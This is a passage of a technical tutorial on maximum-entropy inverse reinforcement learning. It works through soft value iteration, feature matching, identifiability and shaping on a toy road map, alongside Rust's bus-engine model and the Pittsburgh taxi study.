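forward:   D(s) = 0 for every state
           repeat
               D_new(s') = P₀(s') + γ Σ_s Σ_a D(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)
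               D = D_new
           until D stops changing
subtract:  gradient = μ_E − Σ_s Σ_a D(s) π(a|s) φ(s,a)
update:    θ = θ + step size × gradient
```

D(s) is the visitation frequency of s. Heim gives this procedure for γ = 1, with both sweeps running until their tables converge. With a fixed horizon, the forward pass instead advances the distribution one step at a time and stops after T steps.

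At w = 1, D is 1 at home and 0.788 at the junction. Multiplying D by the action probabilities gives, per trip, 0.788 expected uses of the road to the junction, 0.212 of the direct road, 0.576 of road a and 0.212 of road b. The expected length is 0.788 × 1 + 0.212 × 3 + 0.576 × 1 + 0.212 × 2 = 2.424, as before.

The forward pass takes less computation when there are many features, because the backward recursion for ∇V has to compute one number per feature for every state, while D has only one number per state. In a discounted problem, the equation for D is also a linear system, which a program can solve directly instead of iterating. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) does this in a setting where each agent responds to the average behaviour of a large population. Its outer loop is otherwise the same as the one above. It computes the soft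 values by value iteration, gets the visitation frequencies from the linear system, and then takes a gradient step.

Both feature vectors must be totals per trip. If a program averages the demonstrator's features over the steps of each trip but sums the model's, it compares a length of 1.3 with a length of 2.424. No route is shorter than 2, so the model's expected length can never fall to 1.3. The gradient therefore stays positive and w grows without bound.

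### Fitting the ten trips

On this map the likelihood has a simple formula. The soft value of home is log(e^−2w + 2e^−3w), so the average log-likelihood per trip is

L(w) = −2.3w − log(e^−2w + 2e^−3w) = −0.3w − log(1 + 2e^−w)

| w | Expected length | Gradient per trip | Log-likelihood of ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.667 | +0.367 | −10.99 |
| 1 | 2.424 | +0.124 | −8.51 |
| 1.540 | 2.300 | 0 | −8.19 |
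| 2 | 2.213 | −0.087 | −8.40 |
| 3 | 2.091 | −0.209 | −9.95 |

The likelihood is highest when the expected length equals the recorded mean of 2.3. The two longer routes must then have a combined probability of 0.3, so 2e^−w = 0.3/0.7 and w = 1.540. The fitted route probabilities are 0.70 via a, 0.15 via b and 0.15 direct.

Gradient ascent with a step size of 1 moves w from 1 to 1.124 and then to 1.218. It needs just under 30 steps to get within 0.001 of the answer, and each step requires a full planning run. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which on a deterministic map is the variance of the trip length under the soft policy (0.244 at w = 1). Its first two steps move w to 1.507 and then to 1.540. On a map with many features, the curvature is a matrix with an entry for every pair of features, which takes more work to compute.

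Ten trips do not determine w precisely. The curvature at the maximum is 0.21 per trip, so the usual approximation gives a standard error of 1/√2.1, or about 0.69.

The driver went via b twice and direct once, but the model gives these routes equal probability at every w because they have the same length. More data of the same kind would therefore not help it reproduce a two-to-one split. However, the split in this record is no evidence of a preference, since three trips can't divide evenly between two routes. Even a model free to choose any probabilities for the three routes would raise the log-likelihood only from −8.19 to −8.02.

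With 1,000 trips in the same proportions, the improvement would be 17 units, which would make the record about 24 million times as probable. The analyst would have good reason to add a feature that marks the direct road, which lets the model match all three shares. The direct road gets an extra penalty of log 2 = 0.693, and w falls from 1.540 to log 3.5 = 1.253. The estimate of w was biased without this feature because some of the apparent dislike of length was dislike of the direct road.

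Random outcomes can also mislead the analyst when the record is small. Suppose the direct road is replaced by a ferry that takes length 1 to reach and then length 1 or 3 to cross, with equal chance. The average total length is still 3, so the soft policy is unchanged. If the one recorded ferry trip was slow, the mean recorded length is 2.4, and matching it gives w = 1.10. If the crossing was fast, the mean is 2.2, and matching it gives w = 2.08. The driver made the same decisions in both cases, so the exact log-likelihood, which is the sum of Q − V over those decisions, is largest at w = 1.540 either way.

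Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, suggest fixing the mismatch by computing the demonstrator's feature expectations under the known transition model as well. The analyst would then count the ferry trip as length 3, whatever happened on the day.

### The same algorithm from maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey arrived at this algorithm without first assuming that the demonstrator follows a soft policy. They started from feature matching. Many policies can have the demonstrator's feature expectations, and they proposed choosing the one that commits itself least beyond that requirement:

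maximise H(π) = E_π[ −Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ], subject to μ(π) = μ_E

H is the causal entropy, in which each action's entropy depends only on what the agent knows when it acts (a restriction that matters once outcomes are random). To handle the constraint, attach a Lagrange multiplier θ to each feature:

Λ(π,θ) = H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ_E)

Now hold θ fixed and look for the best π. The term θ·μ_E does not involve π, and the rest, θ·μ(π) + H(π), is expected reward plus entropy for an agent with reward θ·φ and temperature 1. Soft value iteration solves exactly this problem, and the maximum is V_θ(s₀). What remains is a function of θ alone:

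g(θ) = V_θ(s₀) − θ·μ_E

Apart from the constant, this is the negative log-likelihood, so minimising g over the multipliers is the same as maximising the likelihood over the reward weights, with identical gradient steps. The lecture slides *Maximum Entropy IRL* present the loop as a game in which the policy responds to the current weights, and the weights are then adjusted to counter the remaining mismatch. Their version returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all iterations. An analyst who wants the reward rather than the behaviour would keep the weights instead.

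Any policy with expected length 2.3 must put 0.7 on the route via a and divide 0.3 between the other two routes. The entropy criterion determines how to divide it. The shares recorded in the ten trips, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, satisfy the length constraint and have an entropy of 0.802. Dividing the 0.3 evenly gives the highest possible entropy, 0.819, so the maximum-entropy policy puts 0.15 on each of the two routes. The multiplier 1.540 is the rate at which the highest possible entropy rises as the required expected length increases. The entropy of 0.819 also equals minus the maximum average log-likelihood, as it should if the two problems are duals.

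For this duality, Ziebart and colleagues require that some policy can achieve the demanded feature expectations and that the fitted distribution gives every action positive probability. They describe the problem as convex, whereas Gleave and Toyer say that it is generally not. The descriptions differ because they use different variables. Feature expectations involve products of action probabilities from successive steps, so the constraint on them is not linear in the individual π(a|s). Ziebart and colleagues instead optimise over the probability of a whole sequence of actions given the states revealed along the way, which makes the constraint linear.

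Ziebart and colleagues also give a reason to want the least committed policy. Suppose the true route shares are unknown except that the mean length is 2.3. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the routes and loses −log p when a route with probability p occurs. With forecasts of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the average loss is 0.819 however the true shares divide between b and direct. With forecasts of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.802 if the true shares match the forecasts, but 0.871 if the last two shares are swapped. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case loss in general, provided the transition model is known and the features match. This guarantee is about prediction, so it does not show that θ describes what the demonstrator wants.

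They also tested the approach on suboptimal behaviour. In a helicopter simulator, they generated five noisy attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long. Maximum margin planning, a competing method, did poorly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. The soft policy can match such features by design. The optimal controller for the learned cost performed at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, which they had withheld. They attribute this guarantee to the cost being quadratic, so it does not apply to road maps.

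In another experiment, which is closer to the three routes, a simulated mechanic tests and replaces parts of a car that won't start. Each action costs the owner money, earns the mechanic a profit and takes time. The fitted model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth as much training data. It did so although its assumptions didn't hold exactly, since the mechanic's choices came from optimal action values plus Gaussian noise, which is not quite the soft policy. However, the fitted model was given the right three features and a complete model of the car.

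### When the likelihood is concave

If the reward is linear in θ, the likelihood L(θ) is concave, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes approaches its highest value from any start. The backward recursion shows why. At the last step, each Q is linear in θ, and V is convex because the log-sum-exp of linear or convex functions is convex. One step earlier, Q is a linear reward plus an average of convex functions, so Q and V are convex there too. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so V_θ(s₀) is convex. L(θ) is a linear function minus V_θ(s₀), so it is concave.

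Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, reach the same conclusion for discounted problems with no final step. They prove that maximum likelihood is the dual of the causal-entropy problem and that the two optimal values agree up to sign. Concavity does not guarantee a unique best θ, because different rewards can produce the same soft policy and therefore the same likelihood for any data.

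Troussard and colleagues state that the log-likelihood of any batch of demonstrations is concave, with gradient μ_E − μ(π). This holds exactly on a deterministic, undiscounted map, but it can fail for a finite batch when transitions are random. Suppose a driver can go straight to work for a reward of zero or take a gamble that leads with equal chance to work or to a junction whose two roads have rewards θ and −θ. In the only recorded trip, the driver took the gamble and arrived at work. The soft policy takes the gamble with probability 0.586 at θ = 0 and 0.818 at θ = 3 or −3, because moving θ away from zero in either direction raises the junction's soft value. The exact likelihood therefore has a minimum at θ = 0, while the feature-matching objective is concave and has its maximum there.

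Even a concave likelihood may have no maximum. If all ten trips had gone via a, the mean length would be 2, which the soft policy cannot match at any finite w, so the likelihood would keep rising as w grew. Ziebart and colleagues note that penalising large weights is a principled way to allow for small samples. For instance, subtracting w²/2 from the log-likelihood of those ten trips puts the maximum at w = 2.05.

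Maximum likelihood also works with a nonlinear reward, such as a neural network that maps a road's description to a number, because the proof of the gradient doesn't use linearity. But the convexity argument fails at its first step, so gradient ascent is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. For example, if the analyst writes the penalty as u² per unit of length to keep it from going negative, the likelihood has two equal peaks at u = ±1.241 and a low point between them at u = 0. The gradient is zero at that low point, so a search that starts there never moves.

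The entropy derivation also no longer applies when the reward is nonlinear, because the policy doesn't have a fixed list of features whose expectations it must match. θ is therefore not a set of multipliers for a constraint that the analyst chose beforehand. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge this but say the method still seems to work well in practice.

### What an unfinished inner loop does

The gradient formula assumes that π is the exact soft policy for the current θ. If the planner stops early, the subtraction uses the visitation frequencies of some other policy, and the gradient is biased.

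If the planner starts with all values at zero and makes only one sweep on the three-route map at w = 1, it computes the action values at home as if the junction were already work. The policy then goes to the junction with probability 0.881 instead of 0.788, its expected length is 2.356, and the gradient is +0.056 instead of +0.124. If every outer step restarts from zero and makes only one sweep, the search settles at w = 1.18, where the one-sweep policy has the right mean length, and further outer steps would not move it to 1.540.

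Zeng and colleagues bound the error in the policy. An action's log-probability is its Q-value minus the log-sum-exp of all the Q-values in that state. If no Q-value is wrong by more than Δ, neither term is wrong by more than Δ, so the log-probability is wrong by at most 2Δ. If the planner also starts from its previous policy, each improvement multiplies the old error by at most γ, while the latest change in θ adds error in proportion to its size. The bias then fades as θ converges, which makes it possible to update the reward after only partial planning.

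A simple test for such errors is to compute the log-likelihood at two nearby values of θ and compare the slope between them with the gradient. Both calculations need a fully converged planner, so the test is practical mainly on small problems.

### Discounting changes the likelihood

The formulas above took γ = 1. With γ below 1, Q contains only γ times the next soft value, and the ordinary log-likelihood no longer telescopes. At τ = 1, and with the demonstrations again following the true transitions, the sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ) has the expected value

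E_D[ Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − V(s₀) − (1 − γ) E_D[ Σ V(sₜ) ]

where the last sum runs over the states after the start. To restore the cancellation, Gleave and Toyer multiply the log-probability at step t by γᵗ. The result is the discounted reward minus V(s₀), and its gradient is the difference between discounted feature expectations.

They call the corresponding product, in which each action probability is raised to the power γᵗ, the discounted likelihood. It is not a probability distribution. On the three-route map with w = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted likelihoods of the routes add up to 1.049, because the exponent brings the probability of the later choice closer to 1.

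Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, offer a more natural reading by treating 1 − γ as the chance that an episode ends after each step, which makes later steps less common in the data. The average log-probability of a state-action pair from the resulting distribution has the same telescoping form, up to a constant factor, and this reading doesn't require raising a probability to a power.

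An analyst can still maximise the ordinary likelihood in a discounted problem. At every recorded step, the gradient then compares the discounted features expected after the chosen action with those expected from the same state under the soft policy. For the ten trips with γ = 0.9, the ordinary likelihood gives w = 1.50 and the discounted likelihood gives w = 1.52. The difference is small because each trip has at most two choices. The choice of likelihood matters more in a long demonstration. At γ = 0.99, the discounted likelihood gives the 500th step less than one hundredth of the weight of the first.

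## Replacing bus engines: the nested loop in economics

Economists were fitting rewards with a soft planner two decades before the first maximum-entropy IRL paper. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust's method has the same two loops described in the previous section, but he derived the log-sum-exp without using entropy.

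### Zurcher's decision

Every month, Zurcher either kept each bus's engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. An old engine costs more to run. It needs more maintenance, and when it breaks down the company loses passengers' goodwill. Rust had no records of most of these costs, so he tried to infer them from Zurcher's choices.

The state is x, the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The rewards are

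r(x, keep) = −c(x)

r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0)

where RC is the cost of a replacement and c(x) is the monthly operating cost. Since subtracting a constant from both rewards changes no choice, Rust set c(0) to zero. In his preferred version, c(x) = 0.001 θx, with x counted in intervals. Replacement resets the mileage to zero.

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and a maintenance diary for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest buses, which provided 8,156 monthly decisions. Only 60 of their engines had been replaced.

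A hard planner facing this problem replaces every engine at the same mileage. Across the fleet, the actual mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, so no single threshold can explain the record. Rust supposed that Zurcher knew things that were missing from the records. For example, a driver might have reported that a bus was running smoothly, or every service bay might have been full that month. Rust considered it inconsistent to solve the hard problem and then add an error term to the predicted decision, because the model would assume that Zurcher optimises and then that he randomly fails to.

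### Log-sum-exp from random payoffs

Suppose an agent knows the value Q(a) of each action and also receives an extra payoff ε(a), drawn independently for each action just before the choice. The agent sees these shocks and takes the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a). The analyst doesn't see them. Rust gave the shocks a type-I extreme-value distribution, also called a Gumbel distribution:

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/τ))

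Its mean is 0.577τ and its standard deviation is 1.283τ. Rust set τ to 1.

The largest total is below x only if every total is below x. Since the shocks are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(max ≤ x) = Π exp(−exp(−(x − Q(a))/τ)) = exp(−exp(−x/τ) Σ exp(Q(a)/τ))

Now let V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ), the log-sum-exp. The sum on the right is then exp(V/τ), and

P(max ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − V)/τ))

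This is the original Gumbel distribution shifted up by V, so the expected maximum is V + 0.577τ.

The choice probabilities follow from the same calculation. For action a to win with a total of x, its own total must equal x and all the others must be lower. The density of this event is

(1/τ) exp(−(x − Q(a))/τ) P(max ≤ x) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ) f(x)

where f is the density of the maximum. Integrating over x leaves exp((Q(a) − V)/τ), which is the soft policy.

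The factor f(x) is the same for every action, so the highest total has the same distribution whichever action produces it. An action with a low Q is therefore chosen only when its shock is large. If we shift the shocks to have mean zero, the average shock on a chosen action is V − Q(a), or −τ log π(a). This equals the bonus that the entropy derivation gave each action. At the junction on the three-route map, road b has a value of −2, and its shock averages 1.313 on the days the driver takes it.

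Shifting the shocks' mean to zero changes the policy only in some problems. Kang shows that in a discounted problem that never ends, shocks with a nonzero mean shift all values equally and leave the policy unchanged. On the three-route map, a trip through the junction includes two shocks and a direct trip only one, so leaving the mean at 0.577 would raise the probability of heading for the junction from 0.788 to 0.869.

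To extend the argument to many steps, Rust assumed that each month's shocks are drawn afresh and affect later months only through the decision. The expected value of the next state is then the log-sum-exp of its action values, and the recursion is soft value iteration.

### Unobserved motives or mistakes

Kang's 2026 lecture note proves that, with mean-zero shocks and τ = 1, the random-shock agent and the entropy-seeking agent have the same Q-values, policy and distribution of trajectories for any reward. No amount of data on states and actions can therefore distinguish them. Kang also describes a 2025 paper with Yoganarasimhan and others that builds a gradient-based estimator on the shared model. Software is starting to combine the two literatures too. *Bus engine replacement* (2026), from econirl, runs several families of estimators on the same simulated bus data with known true parameters.

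But the interpretation matters when someone uses the fitted reward to give advice. Suppose a navigation system makes the driver at the junction take road a every time. If the driver had been responding to real shocks, such as an errand on road b, the average payoff falls from −0.687 to −1. If the driver had been making mistakes, it rises from −1.269 to −1. The data are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the advice helps or harms the driver.

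The random-shock interpretation also explains why the model's predictions change when a mapmaker records two lanes as two roads. The model gives each recorded road its own independent shock, and the best of two draws tends to be higher than a single draw. But a real reason to take road b, such as an errand there, would apply equally to both lanes.

Independence over time is just as doubtful. A worn part that Zurcher noticed in March would probably still be worn in April. Rust tested the assumption by checking whether the previous month's decision helped predict the current one after accounting for mileage. He found strong evidence that it did for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not for the 37 buses from 1975 (p = 0.15), and he suggested that lasting differences between buses might explain the dependence.

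### The estimates

Rust first estimated how fast mileage accumulates, which requires no planning. He then searched for the RC and θ that made Zurcher's decisions most likely, and finally re-estimated all the parameters together. The table gives his results for a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| RC | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
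| θ | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |
| Actual replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 |

Choices alone determine rewards only relative to τ, but Zurcher also supplied the actual cost of a replacement. For the newer buses, 11.73 units correspond to $9,499, so the last row converts at about $810 per unit. (Rust's text gives $3.75 and $1.70, and the first of these does not quite follow from his table.) At this rate, the shocks have a standard deviation of about $1,040, so the unobserved factors in a typical month were worth far more than the extra running cost of another 5,000 miles.

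Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, although each replacement cost about 25% more. According to the model's estimates, he did so because the newer buses' operating costs rose more than twice as fast. The evidence for this is moderate. The two estimates of θ differ by only 1.3 standard errors, though a likelihood-ratio test on RC and θ together, calculated from Rust's reported likelihoods, gives p = 0.014.

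Rust also asked Zurcher which of several fitted curves best described his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the curves from the linear and square-root cost functions, in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent after 350,000 miles. His choice supports the model, but it isn't an independent test, because Rust used it to help select the cost function.

### Newton steps for the inner loop

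Rust called his method the nested fixed-point algorithm. Its inner loop finds the fixed point of the soft Bellman equation.

When decisions are monthly, the discount factor is close to 1, so plain sweeps converge slowly. At γ = 0.9999, the earlier formula gives about 138,000 sweeps for a millionfold reduction in error. Most of these sweeps go toward removing the part of the error that is common to every state, which shrinks most slowly.

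Newton's method removes it in one step. Write TV for the result of one sweep applied to the values V, and P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the current soft policy. The Newton update is

V_new = V − (I − γP_π)⁻¹ (V − TV)

If every value is too high by c, one sweep leaves every value too high by γc, so V − TV equals (1 − γ)c in every state. Each row of P_π sums to 1, so applying the inverse matrix to this constant divides it by 1 − γ, which gives a correction of exactly c.

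In general, V_new is the value of following the current soft policy forever, with entropy bonuses included. Computing it requires solving a linear system with one equation per state, which is easy for 90 states. The same matrix gives the derivatives of V with respect to the parameters, which the outer loop uses to compute its gradient.

Rust's program ran plain sweeps before switching to Newton steps. On an IBM PC, it took two Newton steps and about 60 seconds to compute the 90 values to within 10⁻¹⁶. Evaluating the likelihood and its derivatives over the full data set took another three minutes, so planning took only a quarter of the total time.

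### The dispute over speed and tolerances

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed removing the inner loop. Their method treats the values V as extra unknowns and gives the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser:

maximise over θ and V: L(θ, V), subject to V = T_θ V

The optimiser can violate the constraint during the search, as long as the constraint holds at the end. Su and Judd showed that this approach yields the same estimates as the nested method, and they compared the two methods' speed on simulated bus data.

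The nested method was much slower in their comparison. Slides also titled *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models* reproduce the results. At γ = 0.995, the nested method took an average of 111.60 seconds and 748,487 sweeps per estimation. Constrained optimisation took an average of 0.14 seconds in AMPL, a modelling language that supplies exact first and second derivatives, and 7.90 seconds in MATLAB.

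Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015), a group that included Rust, objected that Su and Judd had used only plain sweeps in the inner loop. Their comment, which *Econometrica* published in 2016, repeated the experiment with Rust's combination of sweeps and Newton steps. At γ = 0.995, a complete estimation with the nested method needed an average of 145 sweeps and 55 Newton steps and took 0.069 seconds, against 0.080 for constrained optimisation in AMPL. Raising γ to 0.9999 barely changed the number of steps. All 1,250 runs of the nested method converged at every discount factor, while constrained optimisation failed in up to 44 runs.

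The nested method also scaled better with the amount of data. A million observations would take about 1.2 seconds with the nested method and 16 seconds with constrained optimisation, according to the lines Iskhakov and colleagues fitted to their timings. The nested method solves the planning problem without using the data, then passes through the data to compute the likelihood. The constrained optimiser has to process the whole data set repeatedly to compute derivatives for many more unknowns.

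These results show that the factor of 800 in Su and Judd's comparison came from the choice of inner solver, but not that nesting is always better. Iskhakov and colleagues tested a single small model and cautioned against generalising from it. They also recommended the constrained method to people who don't want to write a special-purpose solver, as long as the data set is not too large.

A related objection concerns accuracy. Dubé, Fox and Su, in *Numerical Performance of BLP*, studied a nested method for estimating consumer demand, in which the inner loop matches predicted market shares to observed ones. They warned that analysts are tempted to loosen the inner loop's tolerance to save time, and that the resulting error passes to the outer loop and can produce wrong estimates.

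The same thing can happen in the bus problem. At γ = 0.9999, a program that stops when the values change by less than 10⁻¹⁰ may still have errors of 10⁻⁶. If the likelihood is off by a similar amount, and the outer loop estimates its slope by moving θ by 10⁻⁶, the slope could be wrong by about 1. The outer loop might then stop in the wrong place or fail to stop at all. Newton steps can reach a tight tolerance with little extra computation, so there is much less reason to loosen it. Iskhakov and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻¹³.

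### Any value function will do

Better computation cannot resolve the ambiguity in the reward itself. Suppose an analyst knows the policy π exactly, along with τ, γ and the transition probabilities. Choose any function V of the state and define

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E V(s′)

The policy π is exactly soft-optimal for this reward. Adding γ E V(s′) to both sides gives Q(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s). The log-sum-exp of these Q-values is V(s) + τ log Σ π(a|s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. V is therefore the fixed point of the soft Bellman equation for this reward, and the soft-optimal policy exp((Q − V)/τ) equals π.

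Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this result for γ below 1 and show that the formula covers every reward consistent with the policy. They also explain it by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. Rust's problem has 180 unknown rewards and 90 replacement probabilities.

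The three-route map shows why this matters. Its soft policy came from rewards equal to minus the length of each road, with τ = 1 and γ = 1. Setting V to zero everywhere gives a different reward, r = log π:

| Road | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to junction | −1 | −0.238 |
| Direct | −3 | −1.551 |
| Road a | −1 | −0.313 |
| Road b | −2 | −1.313 |

The rewards in both columns produce the same behaviour on the original map. Suppose roadworks divert the direct road so that it ends at the junction. Under the original reward, the predicted probability that the driver takes the short road to the junction rises to 0.881. Under the alternative reward, it stays at 0.788 because the reward for the short road already includes the penalty for the onward trip.

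### Potential shaping

Subtracting one version of the formula from the other shows that two rewards that explain the same policy differ by γ E Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between their value functions. Adding a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward is called potential shaping. Cao and colleagues credit it to a 1999 paper by Ng and others, which showed that it preserves optimal policies in ordinary planning.

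The soft policy is also unaffected, as a short proof shows. Let Q and V be the soft values for r, and try Q − Φ and V − Φ as the soft values for the shaped reward. The Bellman equation for the shaped reward gives

r(s,a) + γ E Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ E[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

as required. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q-value in a state lowers their log-sum-exp by Φ(s), so the new state value is V(s) − Φ(s), also as required. For γ below 1 the fixed point is unique, so these are the soft values. The policy depends only on Q − V, from which Φ cancels. (If trips can end, Φ should be zero at the terminal states.)

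This proof works for any transition probabilities, so shaping is harmless on every map if the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is calculated from where the driver actually arrives. The roadworks example is consistent with this because the alternative reward in the table attached a fixed number to each road, calculated from where that road led before the map changed. An analyst who learns a separate reward for each state and action cannot tell how much of each number is shaping.

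### Fixing one action's payoff

Economists usually settle the matter by assuming that they know the payoff of one action in every state. Kang traces the general result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. Call the known action a₀. Rearranging the inversion formula gives

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − τ log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀]

V is the only unknown in this linear system, which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The inversion formula then gives the rewards of all the other actions.

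In the bus problem the known action is replacement, which costs the same at any mileage and always leads to a fresh engine. The first and last terms on the right are therefore the same for every x, so V(x) is a constant minus τ log π(replace|x). If the monthly chance of replacement rises from 1% to 7%, the value of the bus has fallen by log 7, or 1.95 units, which is about $1,450 for the 1975 buses.

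The result is reliable only if the assumption holds. If an old engine has a lower scrap value, for example, replacement costs more at high mileage than Rust assumed. The estimated operating costs would be wrong in a way that offsets this difference, so no one could detect the mistake from the choices.

Even with one payoff fixed, the choices do not determine the discount factor, because the linear system has a solution for every γ below 1. In Rust's results for the newer buses, a linear cost function gave a log-likelihood of −132.389 at γ = 0.9999 and −134.747 at γ = 0, where Zurcher would ignore the future. When Rust allowed the cost function to take any shape, both discount factors gave −110.832.

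Rust's rejection of the myopic model therefore depends on the functional form he assumed for costs. With linear costs, his test gave p = 0.029 for the newer buses and p = 0.053 for the 1975 buses. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* corrected some discrepancies in how Rust and later archives had processed the data, repeated his estimates and tests, and found essentially the same p-values. The replication does not address the dependence on functional form.

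Rust acknowledged the problem but argued that the myopic model implies implausible costs. Under that model, the monthly cost of running a newer bus would have to rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. The discount factor also affects predictions. For the 1975 buses, the two models predict similar numbers of engine purchases by Zurcher at the actual price, but the myopic model predicts a much stronger response to price changes.

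### A second environment

Additional behaviour can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose the analyst observes the driver before and after the roadworks, and the driver's true rewards are the original ones. Before the roadworks, the log-odds of taking the short road over the direct road were 1.313. Only the short road led to the junction, so the inversion formula gives the short road's reward minus the direct road's as 1.313 − V(junction). After the roadworks, both roads lead there, so the junction's value cancels and the new log-odds, 2, equal the difference in rewards. Therefore V(junction) = 1.313 − 2 = −0.687, which is the correct value.

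The rewards of roads a and b follow from it. Only a constant added to the rewards of both roads out of home remains undetermined, and it can't be inferred from choices on either map because every trip uses exactly one of those roads.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents who share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the same reward, and setting the two expressions equal yields nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. Suppose that shaping the shared reward with one potential in the first environment, and with another in the second, gives the same new reward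 both times. That new reward then explains both policies as well as the true one does, so the analyst cannot tell them apart. (Constant potentials don't count, because they only add a constant to the reward.)

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also covers two experts in the same environment with different discount factors. The second discount factor helps identify the reward because it changes the weight on future values without changing immediate rewards. It would not help if actions had no effect on the next state, since the future would then not affect the experts' choices at any discount factor.

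A deadline can provide similar information. An agent with a fixed horizon and an unchanging reward behaves differently as the end approaches, and these changes give the analyst extra equations. Cao and colleagues consider a deterministic map where the agent can stay at the start and can reach every state within d steps. They show that an analyst who knows the reward at the end can identify the reward up to a constant by observing the policy over a horizon of d + 1 steps.

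All these results assume that the analyst knows the policies exactly. When the policies are estimated, their errors pass through the linear equations, and Cao and colleagues warn that two nearly identical environments can greatly magnify those errors. If the roadworks had changed the driver's choices only slightly, sampling error in a few dozen trips could obscure the difference that identifies the junction's value.

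## Pittsburgh taxi drivers: the first maximum-entropy algorithm

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL with a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their road map had more than 300,000 states, compared with 90 in Rust's planner. Their planner computes the same soft values as Rust's method, but they derived it from a probability distribution over whole paths.

### The trips and the map

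The data were GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The GPS readings were sparse, so the researchers inferred each taxi's route with a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about a car's position at once. They split the traces into trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough.

This gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% that had fewer than 10 road segments, looped too much or were too noisy. They fitted the model to 20% of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 80% (7,403 trips). The training set had only about 1,850 trips, but the model had few weights to learn.

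Each state in their MDP is a road segment, and each of the more than 900,000 actions is a move from one segment to the next at an intersection. A move always succeeds. Each destination gives a slightly different MDP, but the researchers assumed the same reward weights for all destinations, so they could pool trips to different places.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a path by 22 numbers. Some are the miles driven, broken down by road type, by speed level and by number of lanes. The others are the numbers of times the driver went straight or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. The reward of a path ζ is θ·f(ζ), where f(ζ) is the list of these 22 numbers.

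### A probability for every path

Among the distributions over paths that match the drivers' average counts, the one with the highest entropy is the path distribution

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

The sum Z, called the partition function, runs over every path from the start to the destination. On the three-route map with w = 1, Z = e⁻² + 2e⁻³ = 0.2349. Dividing each term by Z gives 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, the same probabilities that soft value iteration gave earlier. The logarithm of Z is −1.449, the soft value of home.

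Adding up the paths one by one is impractical on a real map. A Pittsburgh segment averages about three exits, and three choices at every step give about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 moves. The algorithm avoids listing them by computing a separate Z for each segment, which sums over all the paths from there to the destination.

### The algorithm line by line

For roads where every move succeeds, the algorithm is:

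```
backward
1  Z(destination) = 1, and Z(s) = 0 for every other s
2  repeat N times, for every s except the destination:
       Z(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) × Z(s')
       Z(s)   = Σ_a Z(s,a)
3  π(a|s) = Z(s,a) / Z(s)
forward
4  D_0(s) = 1 at the start of the trip, 0 elsewhere
5  for t = 0 to N−1:
       D_t+1(s') = sum of D_t(s) π(a|s) over all moves into s'
6  D(s) = Σ_t D_t(s)
```

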